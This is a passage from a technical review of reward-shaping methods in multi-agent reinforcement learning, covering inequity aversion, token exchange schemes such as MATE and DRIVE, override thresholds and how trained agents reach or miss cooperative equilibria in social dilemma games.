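The fairness preference removes greed by making it less attractive to exploit a partner, but it also brings back fear by making it worse to be exploited. With p = 0.2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once the weight reaches about 0.06, but cooperation is dominant only above about 0.76. Without the fairness preference, both thresholds are 0.25.

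Wei and colleagues apply the formula to expected long-run returns, so these one-round figures do not carry over directly to their experiments. They trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up, where half of all attempts to clean fail. With the combined preference, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents and none for agents trained on the average of the two rewards. In the shared-average runs, one agent cleaned and the other ate, and they collected 0.18 apples per step, against 0.31 with the combined preference. Agents with a shared goal can therefore settle on an inefficient division of labour, and the fairness preference appears to have helped them avoid it. The combined preference also did best in Harvest, at 0.72 per step against 0.58 for the shared average, but Wei and colleagues trained each method there with only one random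 seed.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) builds fairness in through logarithms. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when

(1 + α) log R ≥ log T + α log S

where α again multiplies the partner's part. The running game has S = 0, whose logarithm is undefined. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the base game's equilibria as they were and gives a threshold of 0.16 for mutual cooperation, about half the 1/3 that plain altruism requires. The corresponding condition against a defector gives 0.76, so here too the fairness preference lowers the first threshold and raises the second. The added constant is not innocent, however. Adding 10 instead of 1 would move the thresholds to 0.28 and 0.40.

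### Aversion to inequality

Hughes and colleagues use an inequity aversion term taken from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. It subtracts α from an agent's reward for each unit by which the agent is behind another player and β for each unit by which it is ahead, averaged over the other players. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the first penalty "envy" and the second "guilt".

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
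|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S − α(T − S) = −4α |
| **Defect** | T − β(T − S) = 4 − 4β | P = 1 |

For the player who is ahead, β works exactly like the weight w, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when β is at least (T − R)/(T − S), which is 1/4. For the player who is behind, α works like a negative weight, because the partner's gain counts as a further loss. Cooperating with a defector was already worse than defecting, and envy makes it even worse. Mutual defection involves no inequality and so brings no penalty. It therefore remains an equilibrium whatever the coefficients, and the game becomes a stag hunt when β is above 1/4.

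Envy also raises the level of trust needed for cooperation in that stag hunt. With β = 1/2 and no envy, cooperating is the better choice if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. With α = 5, the threshold is about 95%.

With the setting that Hughes and colleagues found best, α = 5 and β = 0.05, defecting in the running game is still better than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 3.8 and cooperating yields 3, so greed has fallen only from 1 to 0.8. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields −20, so fear has risen from 1 to 21.

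Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, observed such a failure in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. They use inequity aversion as a baseline, with the same two coefficients, and say it needs careful tuning. But mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round of their game only if β is at least 1/3, so a β of 0.05 could not have made it one.

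### Why the same coefficients helped in longer games

In Clean Up and Harvest, agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of each agent's rewards, which decay over time. A single apple then affects the penalty at many steps. Suppose a total keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next. With β = 0.05, an agent that eats one more apple than everyone else loses 0.05 at once, 0.0475 at the next step and so on. If the others earn nothing in the meantime, the losses add up to 1, the full reward for the apple. A coefficient far too small to change the matrix game can therefore be large enough to change a long one.

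This accumulation matters for Hughes and colleagues' theoretical argument. They consider a short period, before the damage to the shared resource appears, in which each defector earns a little more than each cooperator. A defector's guilt is then β times that extra gain times the share of cooperators in the group. Unless guilt builds up over several steps, it can outweigh the gain only if β is above 1, which is twenty times the value they selected.

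The longer games also let agents fire a beam, an action the matrix lacks, which subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. With two players and α = 5, an agent that is 10 behind loses 50 per step. After hitting the other agent once, it is 39 ahead and, at β = 0.05, loses only about 2 per step. Strong envy combined with weak guilt therefore gives agents a powerful reason to punish whoever takes the most, whereas in the one-shot matrix the same envy can only make cooperation less attractive.

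Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately, in groups of five. In Clean Up, guilt raised the collective return, but envy did not help. The groups with guilt arrived at solutions in which two agents regularly did much of the cleaning. Under guilt, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. Envy can lead an agent to punish free-riders, but this does not make cleaning more attractive.

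The pattern was reversed in Harvest. Guilt brought a small improvement, and envy brought a much larger one even if only one of the five agents was envious. Whether an agent is ahead in Harvest depends on the quickly changing arrangement of apples around it, so guilt is an unreliable signal of when to hold back. A fine from an envious agent, by contrast, reaches an agent while it is overeating. But the fines used up a large part of what the group harvested. Guilt avoided that waste in Clean Up but worked only if most of the group had it, because guilty agents are easy to exploit.

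The researchers also tested delayed penalties, and the benefit disappeared in both games. They conclude that inequity aversion works largely by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise appear much later. The result fits that explanation, but a delay would also weaken a penalty that only changed incentives, because agents would have trouble connecting it with the action that caused it.

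A different definition of guilt can remove mutual defection as an equilibrium. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent estimates what its partner expects to earn and loses θ for each unit by which the partner falls short. If the partner in the running game expects 3 and defects, the agent leaves it 2 short by defecting but gives it 4 by cooperating. With that expectation, cooperation is dominant once θ exceeds 1/2. The paper proves a similar result for the stag hunt, where enough guilt leaves mutual cooperation as the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Both results hold only if the partner expects more than the payoff for mutual defection. After a long run of defection the partner may expect no more than 1, in which case defecting on a defector carries no guilt penalty.

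### The same preferences with estimated rewards

All the preferences so far require an agent to know what others earn. Mohamed and colleagues keep the formulas but use estimates of those rewards instead. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses the same model to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. If all agents value events alike and the predictions are accurate, the shaped game is the same as when agents know the others' actual rewards. Some of their agents also add an estimate of what the other agent is about to earn.

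Their tuned coefficients were quite different from those of Hughes and colleagues. The table compares the returns, in apples per episode, of inequity-averse agents and agents with no social term in Clean Up.

| Agents | Method | α / β | Total return | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No social term | – | 373 | 48 |
| 3 | True rewards | 0 / 0.03 | 820 | 216 |
| 3 | Estimates with look-ahead | 0 / 0.03 | 664 | 160 |
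| 7 | No social term | – | 313 | 5 |
| 7 | True rewards | 0 / 0.03 | 345 | 11 |
| 7 | Estimates with look-ahead | 0.003 / 0.1 | 1,006 | 100 |

Hughes and colleagues chose an α of 5, but the selected α is zero or close to it, which is consistent with their finding that envy doesn't help in Clean Up. Estimates did worse than true rewards with three agents and much better with seven. With five agents, the estimates raised the total from 964 to 1,353 and the poorest agent's return from 96 to 252.

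Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards can mislead an inequity-averse agent. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents with true rewards stopped eating, so the tuned penalty was weak. Counting future rewards credits the cleaner with the apples it will get, which shrinks the apparent gap. They did not test this explanation directly for the larger groups, and the methods they compare also differ in their coefficients.

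Purely benevolent agents, which add a multiple of the others' average running total to their own reward, collected more apples but shared them badly. With seven agents, true rewards and a weight of 0.03, the group collected 2,609 apples while its two poorest members got none. The weight is much smaller than the matrix threshold, but it applies to running totals, so each apple keeps counting in later steps. If the totals kept 95% of their value per step, the weight would add up to 0.6 for every apple.

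In Harvest, inequity aversion with true rewards failed badly, with an average total of −1,935 for seven agents. Only the beam can cause such losses, so the punishment that restrained overeating in Hughes and colleagues' experiments became fighting here. The eight runs differed enormously, with a 95% interval of ±4,576 around the average.

The third game, Escape Room, is simple enough to calculate a threshold by hand. In the five-agent version, three agents must pull a lever in the same step, losing 1 each, to open a door. The other two can then leave and earn 10 each. If two agents are already pulling and two are at the door, the fifth loses 1 by pulling but raises the average reward of the other four from −0.5 to 4.5. Pulling is therefore worthwhile for a benevolent agent if its weight on that average is at least 1/5. With true rewards, the tuned weight was 1 and the group reached the maximum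 total of 17, whereas agents without a social term earned about 0. However, a lone puller loses 1 and helps no one, so nobody pulling remains an equilibrium at any weight.

### Tokens exchanged between peers

Agents can also reward one another. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), which Phan and colleagues proposed in 2022, every token has the same fixed value x. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes MATE's two phases. In the first, an agent sends a token to each neighbour if its own situation is not getting worse, for example if its reward is at least its average for the episode. In the second, each neighbour adds x to its own reward, applies the same test to the sum, and replies with x if the sum passes or −x if it does not.

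When both agents cooperate, each receives a token and a positive reply. When only one cooperates, it receives the defector's token but is still worse off than before, so it replies with −x. Altmann and colleagues give the resulting table, in which two defectors exchange nothing.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + 2x = 3 + 2x | S + x = x |
| **Defect** | T − x = 4 − x | P = 1 |

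When the other player cooperates, a cooperator gains 2x from the tokens and a defector loses x, a difference of 3x in favour of cooperation. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when x is at least (T − R)/3, which is 1/3 here. When the other player defects, a cooperator gains only x, so x must be at least P − S, which is 1 here, for cooperation to match the payoff from defecting. Altmann and colleagues combine the two conditions by requiring a token value of at least max(P − S, (T − R)/3).

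With a token of 0.5, the example game becomes a stag hunt. With a token of exactly 1, a player facing a defector receives 1 for either move, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Only a larger token removes it. The original MATE experiments used a token of 1, and Altmann and colleagues say that other methods have adopted this value without analysis. Fear is also 1 in their own prisoner's dilemma, so the standard token is exactly on the boundary. *MEDIATE* (2024) calls the need to fix the token in advance a central limitation of MATE and aims to remove it.

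The table also assumes that the players have been cooperating, so their average reward is well above the payoff for mutual defection. If both have instead defected for the whole episode, a reward of 1 equals their average and passes the test. Each would then send a token and a positive reply, so both would receive 1 + 2x from mutual defection. A player who switched to cooperating would get only x, so a larger token would entrench defection.

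Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method with no fixed token. Agents exchange the difference between one agent's current reward and the other's average, so the size of the incentive depends on the payoffs. If one player keeps exploiting the other, T and S swap. The running example then has the same table as with w = 1, where each player trains on the partner's payoff, and cooperation is dominant. The effect also depends on history, because a defector's adjusted reward equals the partner's average, which is still about 3 after a long period of mutual cooperation. The first defection therefore earns about as much reward as cooperating, and defecting becomes clearly worse only as the partner's average falls.

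## When a shaping term overrides the base game

Each threshold calculated so far applies to a particular game. A large enough bonus for cooperating makes cooperation the best action in every game with payoffs of similar size, so the agents' best action no longer depends on which of those games they play.

### The override threshold

A shaping term overrides the base game if a player's best action is the same for every base game whose payoffs lie in a stated range. The override threshold is the shaping strength above which this holds.

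For a cooperation bonus, suppose that all base payoffs lie between m and M. A cooperator then receives at least m + λ, and a defector receives at most M. Cooperating is better in every such game if

m + λ > M, that is, λ > M − m

The threshold for the cooperation bonus is the width of the payoff range, which is 4 for payoffs from 0 to 4. With a smaller bonus, defecting still gives the higher reward in the game where cooperating always yields 0 and defecting always yields 4.

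That game is unusual, but the threshold is no lower when only prisoner's dilemmas are considered. With T = 4, R = 3.9, P = 3.8 and S = 0, mutual cooperation is still the best outcome for the pair, but fear is 3.8, so a player facing a defector needs a bonus of more than 3.8 to prefer cooperating. In other prisoner's dilemmas, fear can be arbitrarily close to 4.

The influence of the bonus grows gradually up to the threshold. Suppose we draw T, R, P and S independently and uniformly between 0 and 4. Without a bonus, cooperation is dominant in 25% of the resulting games. A bonus of 1.5 raises this to 65%, and a bonus of 3 raises it to 94%. The payoffs therefore have almost as little influence with a bonus just below 4 as with one just above it.

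The threshold of 4 compares rewards within a single round. In a repeated game, a partner's later moves could make defecting worthwhile. Suppose the partner in the running game cooperates in the first round, then cooperates forever if the player defected in that round and defects forever if the player cooperated. With a bonus of 5 and γ = 0.9, cooperating throughout earns 8 in the first round and 5 in each later round, for a discounted total of 53. Defecting once and then cooperating earns 4 in the first round and 8 in each later round, for a total of 76. The bonus would have to exceed 4/(1 − γ), or 40, to rule out every such case.

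### Removing the dilemma

A shaping term can remove the dilemma while still being far too small to override the game. The dilemma is gone when no player can gain trained reward by defecting at the group's expense. In the running game, a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating is enough. But if R falls from 3 to 2.2, a player facing a cooperator gets 3.7 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so defecting earns more again.

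One can test whether a shaping term overrides the base game by holding the term fixed and varying the base payoffs within the stated range. If the best action changes anywhere in that range, the term has not overridden the game.

### Strength depends on the payoff scale

Multiplying every payoff in the running game by 10 gives T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0. With a bonus of 5, a player facing a cooperator gets 35 for cooperating and 40 for defecting. Against a defector, the player gets 5 for cooperating and 10 for defecting. Defection is dominant again, and the override threshold rises to 40. If we divide the original payoffs by 10, the threshold falls to 0.4. A bonus of 0.5, which left defection dominant in the original game, then overrides every game in the range.

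The multiplied game is strategically the same as the original. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) considers all transformations that calculate a player's new payoff for an outcome from that player's old payoff for the same outcome. Of these, only positive affine transformations preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. They multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number and add amounts that may depend on the other players' actions but not on the player's own.

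A bonus of 1,000 that a player receives whenever the partner cooperates does not change the equilibria of a one-shot game, because the player's own action does not affect the bonus. A bonus for the player's own cooperation does depend on that action, so at any strength there is some game whose equilibria it changes. Adding 10 to every payoff changes neither the equilibria nor the override threshold, which stays at 4 because the width of the payoff range is the same.

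Rescaling the payoffs changes the thresholds of only some shaping terms. Bonuses, fines and tokens are amounts of reward, so their thresholds grow with the payoffs. The other-regarding weight w and the inequity coefficients α and β multiply payoffs or differences between payoffs, so a threshold of 1/4 stays at 1/4. The target-angle penalty of McKee and colleagues depends on the angle of an outcome, which rescaling does not change, but the penalty itself is an amount of reward, so it matters less as payoffs grow.

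### Fixed tokens under changing rewards

Altmann and colleagues prove that agents exchanging fixed tokens, as in MATE, can stop cooperating when rewards change scale. Multiplying all payoffs by c also multiplies the smallest token sufficient for cooperation, max(P − S, (T − R)/3), by c, so any fixed token becomes too small once c is large enough. Their method, DRIVE, avoids this because its incentives grow by the same factor as the rewards.

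They then tested this by changing the rewards during training, which lasted 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each.

| Schedule | A reward u in epoch m becomes | Factor on the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | u(0.001m + 1) | rises from 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | u × e^(−0.001m) | falls from 1 to 0.018 |
| Stepwise increase | u(⌊0.001m⌋ + 10) | starts at 10, rises by 1 every 1,000 epochs |
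| Damped cosine | 0.001 + u(1 − m/4000) cos²(0.002m) | swings between 0 and a shrinking maximum |

The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin game with two or four agents, and a version of Harvest with twelve. In the coin game, an agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The rival methods were MATE with a token of 1, inequity aversion, and LIO (Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents), in which each agent learns how much reward to give the others, up to a cap. Altmann and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times.

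With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in the coin games and Harvest, with DRIVE slightly ahead in the four-agent coin game and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The first three schedules did not significantly change DRIVE's cooperation. Under the damped cosine, its cooperation dipped when the factor came close to zero, which briefly made all payoffs nearly equal, and then recovered quickly. MATE's cooperation fell significantly, sometimes below that of agents with no incentives, in every case except Harvest under the linear increase.

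The exception fits the formula for the token. Altmann and colleagues estimate the average payoffs per step in two-player versions of the coin game and Harvest, which let us calculate how much the payoffs can grow before a token of 1 is too small.

| Game | Greed | Fear | Smallest sufficient token | Largest factor a token of 1 can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
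| Coin game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harvest | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 5 |

The linear schedule ends at a factor of 5, so the token remains sufficient throughout only in Harvest. This is a rough check, since the experiment had twelve agents exchanging tokens at individual steps.

The proof does not explain why MATE also failed when rewards shrank. At the end of the exponential decay, a token of 1 is about 55 times the minimum for the prisoner's dilemma. A likely reason for the failure is that agents that have settled on defection exchange tokens too. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both bring 2 in tokens, so the tokens do not favour cooperation, and the base payoffs hardly matter because the difference between R and P has shrunk to 0.018. In a shorter version of their paper, Altmann and colleagues warn that shrinking rewards can make a fixed incentive "overly strong". *MEDIATE* similarly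 reports that a token of 1 worked in every setting except a coin game with scaled-down rewards.

LIO's cooperation fell in every game except the four-agent coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, its payments were capped at 3, far below the greed of 10 at which the stepwise schedule starts. Inequity aversion never outperformed plain learning in the coin games under changing rewards. The scale of the rewards should not be the reason, because inequity aversion's penalties grow with them. In a single round with the coin game's average payoffs, mutual cooperation would need a β of at least 1/2 at any scale, and the experiment used 0.05.

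The comparison tests robustness without retuning. A designer who knew the new scale could choose a larger or smaller token. DRIVE also depends on agents taking part honestly. According to Altmann and colleagues' analysis, a defector in a two-player game keeps the full T if it does not report its reward, so the temptation to defect would return if agents could choose whether to report.

### Why normalising returns does not help

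Altmann and colleagues normalised the returns of every learner they trained, subtracting each epoch's average return and dividing by the standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by the same factor, such as ten, multiplies the average and the standard deviation by that factor too, so the normalised returns stay the same. A plain learner therefore makes the same updates as before and still learns to defect.

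With a fixed bonus, only the payoffs grow. The table shows a player who tries each action equally often against a cooperator in the running game.

| Base payoffs | Bonus | Cooperate / defect | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 3 / 4 | −1 / +1 |
| Ten times larger | 0 | 30 / 40 | −1 / +1 |
| Original | 5 | 8 / 4 | +1 / −1 |
| Ten times larger | 5 | 35 / 40 | −1 / +1 |

Normalising divides the payoff and the bonus by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. The bonus in the last row is too small before normalising, so it is still too small afterwards. Rescaling the base payoffs before adding the bonus would prevent this.

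### Terms that test the definition

Removing the dilemma, overriding the game and surviving a change of scale are separate properties of a shaping term. The second column below refers to the game used as the running example, and the third to all one-round games with payoffs from 0 to 4.

| Shaping term | Removes the dilemma? | Overrides the base game? | Effect of multiplying payoffs by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
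| Bonus of 1.5 for cooperating | yes | no | defection dominant again |
| Bonus of 5 for cooperating | yes | yes | defection dominant again |
| Equal reward sharing (w = 1/2) | yes | no | none |
| DRIVE's exchange | yes | no | none |
| Fine of 5,000 for defecting after the partner cooperated | no | only after the partner cooperated | none |
| Potential-based term of any strength | no | no | none |

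Under equal reward sharing, players have no conflict of interest in any game, but their best actions still depend on the base game's payoffs. If R in the running game falls to 1.5, each player's trained reward is 1.5 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 1 when both defect. The best reply to a cooperator is now to defect, which also raises the pair's total payoff from 3 to 4.

DRIVE's exchange is harder to classify. It swaps T and S, which makes cooperation dominant in every prisoner's dilemma, whatever the scale. If the stated range contained only prisoner's dilemmas, the exchange would count as overriding them.

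DRIVE's shaping term does not override the base payoffs in any game where they range from 0 to 4, because each agent in effect trains on its partner's payoff. If we swapped the labels in the running example so that "cooperate" named the move that harms the partner, DRIVE agents would choose "defect". Agents with a bonus of 5 for "cooperating" would still choose "cooperate", even though it would now harm their partner.

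A shaping term can override the game in one situation and have no effect in another. For example, when the partner has cooperated, any conditional fine above 4 makes cooperating the better move for all payoffs in the range. The better move still depends only on the base payoffs if the partner has defected.

A potential-based term never overrides the game, however large it is, provided that the conditions of the proof hold.

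### Moral agents trained without the game's payoffs

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) studies how agents with rewards based on different moral theories learn against one another. The moral agents train on the moral reward alone, instead of adding it to their own payoff. In the formula base payoff + λ × term, this is the limit as λ grows without bound.

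| Agent | Trained reward | Uses the game's payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own payoff | yes |
| Utilitarian | sum of both players' payoffs | yes |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | no |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | no |
| Virtue-equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs ÷ their sum) | yes |
| Virtue-mixed | half equality and half kindness, with the kindness reward scaled to 1 | in part |

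Tennant and colleagues chose the value of 5 to send a strong signal, close to the largest payoff in their games. But for agents whose reward leaves out the payoffs, the size of this value doesn't change which action is best. A kindness reward of 0.5 would put the two actions in the same order.

The agents were Q-learners that observed both players' previous moves. Every pairing played 10,000 rounds of each of three games, in 100 separate runs. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and the other games were a volunteer's dilemma and a stag hunt with payoffs from 1 to 5.

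By the end of training, the Utilitarian, Deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated with one another in all three games. Their results against a Selfish agent depended on the game.

| Game | Best reply to a constant cooperator | Selfish agent exploits its partner | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defect | 100% of runs | 0% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | defect | 56–57% | over 40% |
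| Stag hunt | cooperate | up to 43% | over 55% |

These differences can depend on the payoffs, because the Selfish agent trains on them, but they also depend on how learning went. A Selfish agent that had learned the best reply to a constant cooperator would exploit it in every run of the volunteer's dilemma and in no run of the stag hunt. In both games, cooperating and defecting each earn 3 on average against a partner that still moves at random, which may be why the runs split so evenly.

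The kindness agent's reward table is identical in all three games, so its preference for cooperating cannot depend on the payoffs. The Utilitarian agent also cooperates in all three, but it does so because cooperating raises the pair's total payoff whatever the partner does. In a game where the total was highest when only one player defected, the Utilitarian agent's best reply to a cooperator would be to defect.

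The Deontological agent's steady cooperation with a Selfish partner who constantly defects must come from how the program breaks ties, not from the payoffs or the moral norm. After a partner has defected, this agent gets a reward of 0 for either move. Tennant and colleagues started all value estimates at zero. Cooperating never brings a penalty, so the estimate for cooperating stays at exactly zero, as does the estimate for defecting on a partner who has just defected.

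If the game's payoffs were added back to the reward, the kindness agent would still do best to cooperate in a single round, because its bonus of 5 is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in all three games. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the Deontological agent would get 1 for cooperating with a repeat defector and 2 for defecting, so it would retaliate. The Selfish agent could then no longer exploit it in every run.

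Pairs of Virtue-equality agents ended in mutual defection in 50% of runs of the prisoner's dilemma, 40% of the volunteer's dilemma and 48% of the stag hunt. Their reward is 1 whenever both players earn the same, so the best reply in each game is to copy the partner, and mutual defection earns the same reward as mutual cooperation. Virtue-equality agents also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs of the prisoner's dilemma. Tennant and colleagues attribute this exploitation to incomplete learning, and it slowly disappeared with longer training.

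The override calculation explains why the mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent. With equal weights, cooperating brings at least 0.5 from the kindness part, and the equality part contributes at most 0.5, so kindness overrides equality as long as all payoffs are positive. Tennant and colleagues found that only a very high weight on equality made the mixed agent less cooperative.

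In a follow-up study, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used the exact payoffs of the running game to train populations of 16 agents that chose their own partners. They again set the norm-based rewards to 5 and report that smaller values did not affect the overall results. We would expect this of rewards that are never weighed against a payoff, although their size could still have affected how fast the agents' neural networks learned.

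Partner choice gave the Deontological agents a second way to avoid their penalty. An agent that picks a partner who has just defected cannot break the norm, whichever move it makes. In populations where half the agents were Deontological, these agents mostly chose partners whose own rewards favoured defection, and those partners exploited them. About 60% of moves in these populations were cooperative, compared with about 70% where Utilitarian or kindness agents made up half. The Deontological agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type.

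## Why trained agents depart from the calculated equilibrium

The thresholds given so far come from comparing what each action earns. Agents in training have to discover those earnings by playing with partners that are also changing. If the shaped game has two equilibria, we cannot predict from the comparison which one the agents will reach. Even if only one action is best, noisy or rare feedback can keep agents from finding it.

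### Two equilibria and their basins

In one stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays 5, lone cooperation 1, lone defection 4 and mutual defection 2. If the partner cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 5y + (1 − y) = 1 + 4y and defecting earns 4y + 2(1 − y) = 2 + 2y, so cooperating is better when y is above 1/2. A bonus of λ for cooperating lowers this threshold to (1 − λ)/2, or 1/4 when λ is 0.5. Fear is 1 in this game, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium until the bonus exceeds 1.

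The starting points from which learning leads to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes a simple case. Each player has a belief about how likely the partner is to cooperate, plays the best reply to that belief, and adjusts it after seeing the partner's move. If both beliefs start above the threshold, both players cooperate, which raises the beliefs further. If both start below it, both players end up defecting. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the learning rule. The table assumes that starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

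| Bonus | Threshold | Both start above | Both start below | One on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| Above 1 | none | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Even a bonus too weak to remove the bad equilibrium can more than double the share of starting points that are certain to lead to cooperation.

Some reward terms never remove the mutual-defection equilibrium but still make it hard to stay in. Suppose players in the report's example prisoner's dilemma get a bonus of λ only when both cooperate. Cooperating is then the better reply if the partner cooperates with a probability above 1/λ, which is 50% for a bonus of 2 and 1% for a bonus of 100. A partner that has settled on defection but picks a random move in 10% of rounds still cooperates in 5% of them, so with a bonus of 100, cooperating against it is better. A reward term can also shrink the range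 of starting points from which agents learn to cooperate, as strong envy did when it raised the required level of trust from 50% to 95%.

### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer applied this analysis to agents that put some weight on their partner's payoff. They proved that the basin of mutual cooperation in a stag hunt grows with either player's weight. If even one player's weight is high enough, learning always leads to mutual cooperation, except from unstable starting points. A designer who controls only one of the agents therefore has a selfish reason to make it prosocial.

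In the first experiment, mutual cooperation paid 2, defecting always paid 1, and a lone cooperator received a lower payoff S, which varied. A selfish player should cooperate if the partner does so with a probability above (1 − S)/(2 − S), which is 3/4 when S is −2. Setting w to 1/2 halves that threshold, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium because a lone cooperator's trained reward, (1 + S)/2, is still below 1. Consistent with this calculation, prosocial agents reached mutual cooperation more often than selfish ones, but not always. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as changing both.

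The effect was weaker in larger groups. With five agents on a star-shaped network, one prosocial agent at the centre could greatly improve the outcome, but a single agent had little influence when all the agents were connected to each other. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort by any player determines how well a shared project goes, the group coordinated poorly even if all five were prosocial. An agent that works harder than the player making the least effort reduces its own payoff without helping anyone, so caring about the others gives it no reason to do the extra work.

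Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained neural networks on games played over many steps. In one, two agents could wait for plants to mature, when the plants were worth more to both. A single prosocial agent helped, because random movement often led agents to mature plants by accident. In another, a stag chased the nearer agent, and the two had to step on it together. Early in training, the chased agent usually hit the stag alone and was penalised, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt. Both equilibria paid the same as before, but the agents almost never experienced the better one.

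### A bonus for taking turns with electricity

A more recent case is *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, whose agents schedule household appliances. They receive the cooperation bonus only if three conditions hold:

- the agent accepted a higher cost than its best reply would have brought;
- its own cost was below its average;
- the population's cost was below its average.

The bonus is Ω × (the extra cost the agent accepted) ÷ (its total cost for the episode), where Ω is the "large positive number" mentioned earlier.

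The study first analyses a small game between two households. Each pays 1 if both run an appliance at their preferred time. If only one moves to another time, it pays 1 + p and the other pays nothing, with p between 0 and 1. If both move, each pays 2 + p. Taking turns costs each household an average of (1 + p)/2 per round, which is 0.75 when p is 0.5. The households can take turns if one starts at the preferred time, the other starts by moving, and each then copies the other's last choice.

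The researchers ran 1,000 simulations from random starting mixtures of strategies, with p = 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.51 and no bonus, most populations ended with everyone using the preferred time. More populations took turns at a discount factor of 0.95. With Ω set to 100, populations learned to take turns at both discount factors.

At a discount factor of 0.51, a household without the bonus gains by moving in the first round only if more than 97% of its possible partners will copy it, assuming the rest never move. The bonus, worth 49 per round in a game whose costs range from 0 to 2.5, lowers this threshold to 0.5%. Staying at the preferred time forever is still an equilibrium, but its basin of attraction is now very small.

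In a fuller simulation, two households each scheduled two appliances. This game has two equilibria, one of which is best for the whole system. Agents without the bonus tended towards the worse equilibrium, and agents with it found the better one "more frequently". The study plots average cost but gives no count of runs for either condition, so it is unclear how much more often agents with the bonus found the better equilibrium.

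The training details also make the cause hard to isolate. The bonus had a weight of 0.99 and the electricity cost a weight of 0.01. As printed, the algorithm applies these weights only in episodes that meet the three conditions, so an agent that met them gained the bonus and also avoided 99% of its electricity cost. The bonus may have guided agents towards a better equilibrium of the base game, but the base costs had little effect on the reward in those episodes.

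### When more weight brings less cooperation

Increasing the weight on a shaping term that favours cooperation can reduce cooperation. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) reports one such case. Ten Q-learners met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator lost 1 and its partner gained 5. Each agent had a good or bad reputation, which its partners could see. A central rule gave a good reputation to agents that cooperated with partners who had a good reputation and defected against those who had a bad one.

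Game theory predicts that this rule can sustain cooperation, but defection is also an equilibrium, and ordinary Q-learners mostly learned to defect. Anastassacos and colleagues added an "introspective" reward, the payoff an agent's current policy would earn against a copy of itself. They varied the share of the training reward that came from introspection.

If the copy always makes the same move as the agent, cooperating loses 1 in the real encounter and gains 4 in the imagined one, so it should be better whenever introspection makes up more than 1/5 of the reward.

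Unlike the calculated curve, the trained agents' cooperation, measured as the share of the highest possible payoff, peaked at an introspection level of 0.8 and then fell to about 0.5 at a level of 1. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the fall to noise in the introspective reward, which at full strength "completely drowns out the signal from the environment". The exact position of the peak is uncertain because they elsewhere call 0.6 the optimal level, and their printed formula attaches the parameter to the game payoff instead of to introspection.

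A more specific cause may be how the reward is computed. The move in the imagined encounter depends on the agent's own reputation, whereas the move in the real encounter depends on the partner's. The imagined payoff can therefore be the same whether the agent has just cooperated or defected. At full introspection, the agent would then have little basis for distinguishing its two actions, which would explain a result close to one half.

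Introspection also left a coordination problem unsolved. Some agents learned to cooperate with partners labelled "good", while others learned the reverse and cooperated with those labelled "bad". At the 0.6 level, agents used such conditional strategies almost 90% of the time, but cooperation reached only 75%. Without any introspective reward, replacing two of the ten learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with "good" partners reliably led the others to adopt that convention.

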